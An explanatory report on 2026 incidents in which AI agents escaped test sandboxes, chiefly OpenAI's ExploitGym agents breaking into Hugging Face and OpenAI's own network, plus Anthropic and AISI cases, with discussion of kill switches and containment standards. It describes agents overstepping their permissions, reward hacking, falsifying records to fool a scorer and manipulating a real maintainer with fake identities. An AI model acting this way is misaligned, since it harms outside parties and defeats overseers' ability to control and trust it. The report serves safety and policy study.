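# Kill switches and biosafety-style containment levels for AI laboratories

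## What an AI lab leak is, and the two responses proposed

An AI lab leak happens when an AI system, or a copy of it, acts or runs outside the boundary its developer set, without anyone intending it. The name comes from biology, where a lab leak is the accidental escape of a germ from a laboratory. Policy discussion has centred on two responses. One is a set of graded containment standards for AI companies, modelled on the four biosafety levels that biological laboratories follow. The other is a kill switch, which is any prepared way to stop an AI system quickly in an emergency.

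The phrase spread in the summer of 2026, after AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A newsletter issue titled *OpenAI's Lab Leak* appeared in July, and by August security researchers were using the phrase for all failures of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*. The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) finds the comparison unflattering to AI labs, noting in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* that her own field is subject to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international regulation.

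### From training to release

A frontier AI company is one that builds the most capable general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes building such a model in overlapping stages. Staff gather and clean an enormous collection of text, images and other material. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model processes billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes mistakes, the training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's small processing units. A trained model is a file of these numbers, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run it.

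Post-training turns this raw model into something people can use. Staff train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want, test the result, and repeat until it meets their specification. Engineers then add other software, such as a chat window, a connection to the web, or filters that block harmful requests and answers. The model and this software together form a system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such software. Deployment is the last step before monitoring and updates. A company can deploy a system solely for its own use, so a model may do real work for some time before any customer sees it.

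A model by itself only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and lets it take many steps towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as working with little to no human oversight. Tools matter for leaks because they may give an agent several ways to email someone, which a model alone cannot do.

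Testers therefore run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate what runs in it, for example by restricting internet access and permission to read or change files. They depend on the sandbox most when testing dangerous abilities, because the filters that protect ordinary users are often turned off for these tests. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into computers learns little from a model that refuses to try. OpenAI ran its July tests with certain safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, add that the models lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity.

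### Breach and self-exfiltration

A leak takes one of two forms. In a containment breach, an agent acts on outside systems while the model still runs on the developer's or tester's computers. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control.

By OpenAI's account, the July break-in was a containment breach. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) distinguishes this from self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. In July the agents reached the internet, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, which someone could have unplugged as a last resort. After self-exfiltration, the developer could switch off its own copy, but the other would keep running on someone else's hardware.

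A breach and a self-exfiltration can look the same from outside for a while. Both can begin when an agent gains a network connection it should not have, and the difference is whether a very large file, the model's weights, then went out over it. People without access to the logs cannot tell. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a newsletter post about the July events, makes this complaint. It concedes that an escaped copy does not seem all that likely, but argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate after every escape that there isn't one. A commenter doubted that a big model could hide for long, since it would fill the memory of whatever machines it ran on and their owners would probably notice. Even if that is right, the demand is still reasonable, because a company that does not know which kind of leak it has had does not know whether switching off its own machines has ended it.

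A breach can also leave behind programs that an agent has planted on outside machines, accounts it has opened and passwords it has collected, all of which may outlast the model's shutdown. These do not count as self-exfiltration because they are not the model itself.

The words "without anyone intending it" refer to people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly says in a footnote that "unintentional" means no human intended the outcome, and doesn't address what the AI intended. An event can therefore be a leak whether the agent was scheming, had misread its instructions, or was only pursuing a test score too hard. This avoids the dispute among experts over the word "rogue", which many headlines used in July. Alan Woodward, one of the experts Scientific American interviewed, denied that the agent had really run amok, but the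 incident still counts as a leak.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people cannot reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. A leak is an event that may or may not cause that state.

Published definitions of loss of control differ in how much they require. For Bengio and colleagues, systems must come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risks of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The July breach was a loss of control under the last of these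 definitions but not under the first, because the agents could still be shut down. The definition at the start of this passage leads to a less reassuring answer, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but only if someone there knew they were out.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, ranging from a chatbot that slips past one guardrail to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown. A policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date", and it may be a mistake to look for a sharp line between what counts and what doesn't. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which does safety testing for AI companies. He told Fortune, for *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), that the breach should be a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously because no human was in the loop, nobody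 intended it and it did real harm. His view is compatible with the worst form of loss of control not having happened yet.

People can also lose control of a system that never leaks. An institution can hand so many decisions to AI that nobody can practically take them back, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. A better sandbox or a faster off switch does little about it.

### Accidents, theft and misuse

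Biologists have a pair of words that help to mark off leaks from their neighbours. Biosafety is the management of accidents, errors and other inadvertent harms, in the wording of GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a paper on AI-assisted biology from a research organisation that studies AI governance. Biosecurity deals with people who mean harm. Its measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and controlling which staff can reach them, mainly reduce the risk that someone diverts a germ or releases it on purpose. (Some writers use "biosecurity" more widely. Bengio and colleagues stretch it to protection against natural outbreaks as well.)

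An AI lab leak is a biosafety problem in this sense. Theft of weights by an outsider is a biosecurity problem because a person planned it, although, like self-exfiltration, it can end with a copy running on computers the developer does not control. Releasing an open-weight model is a third case, in which the developer chooses to put the weights on the internet for anyone to download, run and modify without restriction. That choice may be unwise in a given case, but once the weights are public, there is no longer a boundary for the model to cross.

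Misuse by customers is the problem most easily confused with a leak, because it also causes harm outside the laboratory. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants, who used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other tools for purposes including the design of explosive devices. In both cases the companies had already made the models public and the danger came from what users asked of them, so a stronger sandbox at the laboratory would not have helped. Developers' policies already forbid terrorist use, and the further remedies are vetting users, monitoring accounts and blocking suspicious requests.

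The division is less clean in practice. GovAI notes that tracking dangerous materials also prevents accidents, and that physical containment also prevents some misuse. The same should be roughly true of AI. A limit on how much data can leave the machines that store the weights would obstruct both a spy and a model trying to copy itself, even if no one knew which was moving the data.

### Four invented cases

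Suppose testers place an agent in a sandbox with an imitation mail server, and the agent finds a working route to the internet and emails a real stranger. This is a leak, specifically a containment breach, even if the email is harmless, because the definition does not depend on severity. If the testers had instead given the agent a working mail account and permission to use it, emailing the wrong person would be a mistake but not a leak, because the agent would have stayed within its boundary. A weakness of this definition is that it depends on where the developer sets the boundary, so a company that allows its agents to do more will have fewer leaks to report than a stricter company with identical agents.

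A spy on the staff who copies a model's weights to a drive and carries it out of the building has committed theft. The consequences could be worse than those of most accidents, but the spy intended to remove the weights, and the model did nothing to cause it.

If a company publishes a model's weights and a gang uses the model to run a fraud two years later, that is misuse of an open-weight model, not a leak. A leak requires an unintended crossing of the boundary, and here the company removed the boundary itself, even though it didn't want the fraud.

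The hardest case to classify is an agent that exceeds its permissions inside the company's own network. Suppose an agent assigned to repair one program uses a password it has come across to open the payroll database, and no outsider notices. By the definition this is a leak, because the agent crossed a boundary the developer had set, which makes it a containment breach, though a small one. Someone who reserves "leak" for harm to the public would call it a near miss. The biological comparison also leans that way, since the flask has broken outside the safety cabinet but the laboratory door is still shut. Counting it as a leak is useful in practice, however, because an agent that crosses an inner boundary to finish a job may cross an outer one for the same reason. According to OpenAI's own account of the events in July, the models exploited the company's internal research infrastructure as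 well as Hugging Face.

### Preventing a leak and limiting one

Containment is meant to prevent a leak by keeping an agent and its weights inside the boundary. It includes the sandbox, limits on network traffic, and rules about who may run which model on which machines. Graded standards add the biosafety principle that a laboratory's precautions should grow stricter as its contents grow more dangerous. A kill switch is used once a leak has begun or looks imminent. It can limit what an agent does next but can't undo what the agent has already done.

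Factories have long divided the work this way. Guards keep hands away from the blade automatically, and the emergency stop is there for when the guards fail. Unlike an ordinary off switch, the emergency stop halts the machine as fast as possible, even if that damages it, and a panicking bystander should be able to use it. Its drawback is that somebody has to notice the danger first. This is probably a bigger problem for AI, since an agent misbehaving on a network is much harder to see than a jammed saw. A kill switch for AI is also in practice a set of controls rather than a single red button, because halting the model, cutting its network connection and cancelling its passwords are separate operations. An operator may also prefer to throttle a system, slowing or restricting it without stopping it.

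A kill switch depends on containment because it works on computers the developer controls. It is suited to a containment breach but is of little use against a copy running elsewhere. Containment that fails to hold the agent is therefore still useful if it holds the weights, because the switch can still reach the agent.

Both responses became political proposals in 2026 because the July breach gave legislators an actual case. FindLaw reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make frontier developers keep the ability to slow or shut down dangerous systems, came soon after OpenAI's admission. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published on the website of the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, cites incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, IBTimes UK found that the comparison with COVID-19 was being used in the argument over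 regulation. The comparison helped the case for containment rules because it presented the breach as a failure of laboratory safety.

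## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented AI lab leak of 2026, because there are two long accounts of it, both published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and the other came from two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. This second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The two accounts agree on most of the events, but differ somewhat on the agents' motive and more seriously on whether the agents managed to falsify the logs.

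### OpenAI's test and its boundary

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% are impossible, and OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so the trouble came overwhelmingly from agents that were stuck.

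About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model sold to the public, but without the filters that customers get.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet and no sanctioned way to contact the others. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them Artifactory, a shared service that could reach the internet and fetch software packages for them. Containment failed at Artifactory, which had security flaws that neither OpenAI nor the company that makes it knew about.

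### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came two months earlier, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 8 May an agent was given a spreadsheet task that required online files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the service asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found notes there and added their own. By 26 May some had used the service to get online. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

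On the same day, agents in another workload, which did have limited web access, found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used the tokens to write files to the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. The incident still looks like a containment breach, since permission to fetch web pages presumably did not include using strangers' accounts.

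On 26 June, ExploitGym agents gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Responders found out only then that the agents had administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with fixes and reported the flaw to its maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

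Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the staff had the right evidence and had correctly worked out what was producing it, but they had no rule that treated agents talking to each other through a back channel as a reason to stop. According to OpenAI, even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant.

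The rebuild erased the board but not the behavior that training had reinforced. Some of the agents OpenAI launched in July ran on a model trained while the old board existed, and on 8 July they found a new way to leave notes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents reached a public website just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. That evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task started what became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and posted over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined. About 700 of those that joined went on to attack Hugging Face.

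The 1,200 agents on the message board had some central organisation. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and this second agent then gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the second agent. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the other agents. One, which still had a very large budget, wrote "Sacrifice rational" before it agreed to end its run early.

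On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning an agent used another security flaw, in Hugging Face's own systems, to read internal files. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). By the end they had run code on 41 production machines, collected credentials for several internal services, and downloaded private datasets and four private code repositories.

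The agents also stored stolen material in an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name, and used a computer that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, as a staging post. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI eventually reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. This matters because many other people download and run them.

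### Who noticed, and how it stopped

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort real signals from noise, and its staff shut the agents out on 13 July. The company later released a forensic timeline, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that records roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

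By then the attack had already faded, for reasons nobody has explained. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped simultaneously, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline. If so, that process helped stop the attack by luck, since no one at OpenAI seems to have intended it to.

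Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who ran the agents or which model powered them. Its staff had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, apparently because a file full of attack commands looks the same whether an attacker or a victim submits it. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data.

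The alert that finally prompted OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned new activity in OpenAI's own network rather than Hugging Face. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the intervening five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets (including credentials for the security monitoring tool), took control of an underlying machine, and created a new administrator account. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and regained access using key material that earlier agents had left behind.

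On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI learned from this that the attack in the news had probably come from its own test (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July in a notice titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.

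OpenAI stopped the test sooner than it stopped the model. It had blocked ExploitGym entirely by the end of 20 July. It reported that all workloads for that family of research models were shut down by 23 July, and it halted training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. OpenAI controlled every machine involved, and nothing in its account suggests that the model resisted, but it took ten days from the alert to find everything that was running.

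### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. It says the agents were cheating by looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but give a stranger explanation of how they went about it.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. They held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but much of the agents' later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how to get past one.

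The evidence for this reading is decent but not conclusive. An AI classifier reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Their reading is therefore closer to OpenAI's than it first appears. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing grade, and neither describes a wish to harm Hugging Face or to escape from OpenAI.

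The attack is harder to explain as confusion about the rules, because the agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, put the idea to the board, and dropped it when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. The objection was odd, given that the email would have been sent from a hacked computer. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

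OpenAI traces some of this to training. Its review of old training runs found that agents had earned rewards for getting around broken or incomplete tasks by unintended means, which would have taught the model to do it more. Agents probed their surroundings more often as one such run went on. OpenAI also reports, as a preliminary result from its own test, that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with ordinary ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. If the result holds up, it suggests that the evaluation's stripped-down conditions mattered a lot.

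### How far to trust the investigation

The two accounts conflict on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions, which matters for any future investigation. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had made the record differ from what happened. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. Perhaps both statements are true because the transcripts and the monitors' logs are different records, but neither report explains this. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

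They describe the limits of their own work at length. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also draws attention to the narrow window of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards was also outside the scope of their work.

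The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read it for them. They caught it making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The basic counts are probably sound, because they are based on a large dump of messages that the investigators could trace to individual agents. Claims that agents did not do something, such as hide things from humans, deserve less confidence.

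A reader commenting on a copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and wanted the law to require companies to admit them after serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues view the arrangement more favorably, but they admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. That seems like a good argument for the reader's position.

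### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic looked for cases of its own after OpenAI's announcement and found some. Each occurred during a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard security drill in which the player must find information hidden on another machine. Anthropic ran these tests with Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). As at OpenAI, they ran without the usual filters and monitoring, though Anthropic says they kept their safety training.

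The test environment was supposed to be a closed network, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no real internet access. Defense One (2026) reports that they therefore treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise. The models got into systems belonging to three real organisations.

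Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports three incidents across six runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. That rate, about one run in 23,500, probably shouldn't reassure anyone, because the total includes every run in which Claude *could potentially* have got online, and in many of those the connection may well have been closed. It would be more useful to know how often a model attacks a real system once it has an open connection and a plausible target, but these numbers aren't enough to calculate that.

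No one seems to have noticed the incidents at the time. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations were unaware that anything had happened. These are probably the "two organizations we were able to reach" mentioned in Anthropic's post. It is unclear whether the third noticed. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, told Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, and published its post on 30 July. The runs under review went back to April, so a breach could have gone undetected for more than three months.

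### Open doors and broken locks

All of these are containment breaches, but the OpenAI and Anthropic cases are evidence of different things. Anthropic's models did not have to bypass any safeguards to get online, because someone had left them connected while telling them that they could not reach the real internet. This shows a failure in testing practice, but it gives little evidence about whether the models would break out of a working sandbox or attack a system that they recognised as real. Testers can also prevent this failure fairly easily by checking for an internet connection before they start.

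OpenAI's agents got through a boundary that people had built with some care and repaired days earlier. The agents often wrote that their targets were off limits, but they still reached them through flaws that the software's maker hadn't known about. No pre-flight check would have caught those flaws. But OpenAI's case also involved plenty of human carelessness, as Anthropic's did. The agents all shared one service and, until July, one set of login details for it, and staff let the June run continue after an alert.

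The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. The testers had switched internet access on and the safety classifiers off, so the agents could reach outside systems without escaping, and the only remaining limit was their instructions about what they could touch. About 8% of the runs included unsanctioned actions, a far higher rate than Anthropic's, but the two figures are not comparable because the institute's runs had a live connection, while perhaps few of those in Anthropic's huge archive did. Dubach notes that OpenAI has described incidents involving the institute and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

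The year's other incidents include cases with Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests, one on 18 June that involved Australia's Medicare portal, and one in an OpenAI training run on 20 September.

### How long discovery took

The dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches of May to July show where the time went.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public learned | How the boundary failed |
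|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training agents get online and write to Hugging Face | 26 May | Staff saw some of it at around the same time | August (10 to 13 weeks later) | Some agents overcame it; others misused limited web access |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package service | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; full extent on 5 July (9 days) | August (6 to 9 weeks later) | Agents overcame it |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July, with internet access from 8 July | 20 July (9 days after the attack began) | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Agents overcame it |
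| Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems | 19 July | Alert the same day; runs stopped from 5½ hours later | By 5 August (within 17 days) | Agents overcame it |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Between April and July | 24 July (up to about 16 weeks) | 30 July (6 days after discovery) | Testers left it open |

The companies told the public within a week of learning that they had harmed an outsider, but they were slow to find out. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with Hugging Face, and did so through a phrase in someone else's investigation. Anthropic started looking only after another company's scandal. In the incidents in the top two rows, OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem almost immediately, but the public heard about it months later, as background to the more serious July attack. If that attack had failed, people outside the company might never have heard about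 the May and June incidents.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs on its agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But a person also received the June alert in time to act, and let the run continue.

### Whether any model copied itself out

Neither company's account describes self-exfiltration. The evidence that none occurred is fairly strong for Anthropic, which says these tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. If that is right, the models had no route to their own weights.

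OpenAI's case is less clear. Its report lists in considerable detail what the agents took: credentials, code, datasets and keys. The agents' recorded motives also give little reason to expect that they tried to copy the model, because a copy on someone else's computer would not have helped them pass ExploitGym. But on 19 July agents held administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research network and had read hundreds of its secrets. The report does not say whether any of those secrets would have given access to the stored weights. The outside investigation cannot settle this because it did not cover that day.

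Afterwards OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, deleted the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. A careful company would do this whether or not it suspected a copy had got out. Probably none did. OpenAI could help confirm this by publishing what its traffic records show for 19 July, which its report leaves out.

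## Whether accidental loss of control from a laboratory is a realistic risk

In the AI lab leaks of 2026, the agents ran on computers that somebody could have switched off. The leaks therefore don't settle whether an accident in a laboratory could end with people unable to stop a system. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. AI agents sometimes act outside their bounds.
2. Containment fails often enough to matter.
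3. A system that gets out can keep itself running.
4. It can do severe harm.
5. People will not stop it in time.

A leak requires only that an agent oversteps its limits and that containment fails. A catastrophe is much less likely because it requires all five premises to hold. But multiplying five separate probability estimates would probably understate the risk of catastrophe, because the premises are linked. A model that is good enough at hacking to break out is also likely to be better at finding computers to run on and at doing damage.

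Bengio and colleagues divide the question into what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach, they reported that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

### Agents sometimes act outside their bounds

Of the five premises, this one has the strongest evidence. The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches both support it, and so do tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in late July, which are harder to attribute to an honest mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access to download tools. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose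 changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had never before seen an agent aim this kind of manipulation at real people.

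In at least one earlier case, an experimental agent reportedly broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described the incident in a December 2025 study, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

The main objection is that the test conditions produced the behavior, since an agent told to hack will hack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urges readers to keep the July breach in perspective because OpenAI had deliberately turned the guardrails off and was measuring the upper limit of what the model could do, not its normal behavior. AISI also cannot be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

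Laboratory research has the same weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. None scored high on external validity, which is how well a finding carries over to real use. The review calls loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event.

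The objection is mostly right for ordinary customers of products like ChatGPT. It is weaker for lab leaks, because AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in tests of frontier models. The evidence is therefore a fairly good guide to what happens inside an AI company. Impossible tasks also don't fully explain the agent's behavior, since in some of the July runs it overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

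The review also argues that researchers may never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, because collecting it would be irresponsible. This is a reason to take the incidents seriously. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and the accidents of 2026 have since provided some evidence that researchers could not responsibly have set out to collect.

### Containment fails often enough to matter

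How often is enough depends on how many times a laboratory runs its tests as well as on how often a single run goes wrong. The July figures from AISI show how fast a modest rate adds up. Ten of the 122 runs contained at least one unsanctioned action, which is 8.2%. Suppose that every run had this same chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that one run passes without incident is then 91.8%, and the chance that 20 runs all do is 91.8% multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 18%. The chance of at least one unsanctioned action is what remains:

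1 − (1 − 10/122)^20 ≈ 0.82

So a laboratory that repeated the test 20 times would have about an 82% chance of at least one unsanctioned action.

The result holds only under those assumptions, and the real runs did not meet them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. When bad runs cluster like this, a batch of 20 is more likely to contain none than the formula suggests.

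The rate also differs widely between models. Mythos 5 had nine of the ten bad runs, a rate of 21% over its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, or about 3%, and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. Over 20 runs, the formula gives 99% for Mythos 5 and 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 82% using the average rate.

The figure is useful for showing how often agents overstep once testers have removed most of the barriers, but it cannot be carried over to ordinary operation either. The testers had opened internet access, disabled the filters, and given no specific instruction against using the connection on real people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. A customer's agent normally has its filters on and mostly works on tasks where attacking a stranger would not help. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior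 is in other contexts.

Anthropic's archive is the reverse case, with a low rate, about one run in 23,500, but a very large number of runs. Under the same assumption of independence, a company that did 100,000 runs at that rate would have a 99% chance of at least one incident. A company could plausibly do that many in a year, since OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents for its July tests alone.

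Critics with a background in security reply that all this reflects bad engineering, which people know how to fix. The law professor Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that the models got out because "someone left the door open." In her account, OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its own containment and exposed another company to harm. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off," and cites Jake Williams of IANS Research, who observed that a report of an escaped model can be read as an admission that the sandbox was built wrong. She proposes the usual remedies for firms that cut corners: mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to outsiders.

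Klonick wrote on 29 July, four weeks before the two long accounts of the breach came out, and they support her only in part. The decision to let the June run continue looks like ordinary carelessness, but the previously unknown flaws in the package service do not.

Even so, blaming leaks on carelessness gives no reason to expect fewer of them unless something makes the companies more careful, and care may not be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems produce sooner or later, even with competent people in charge. If these leaks are accidents of this kind, better practice would make them rarer without ending them. Containment does fail, whether through negligence or complexity, and the dispute is over what to do about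 it.

### A system that gets out can keep itself running

There is much less evidence here. To keep going after its developer switched it off, a model would have to copy its weights out, find suitable hardware, pay for it or steal it, and avoid discovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists autonomous replication, the ability to do all this without human help, among the precursors that researchers can track.

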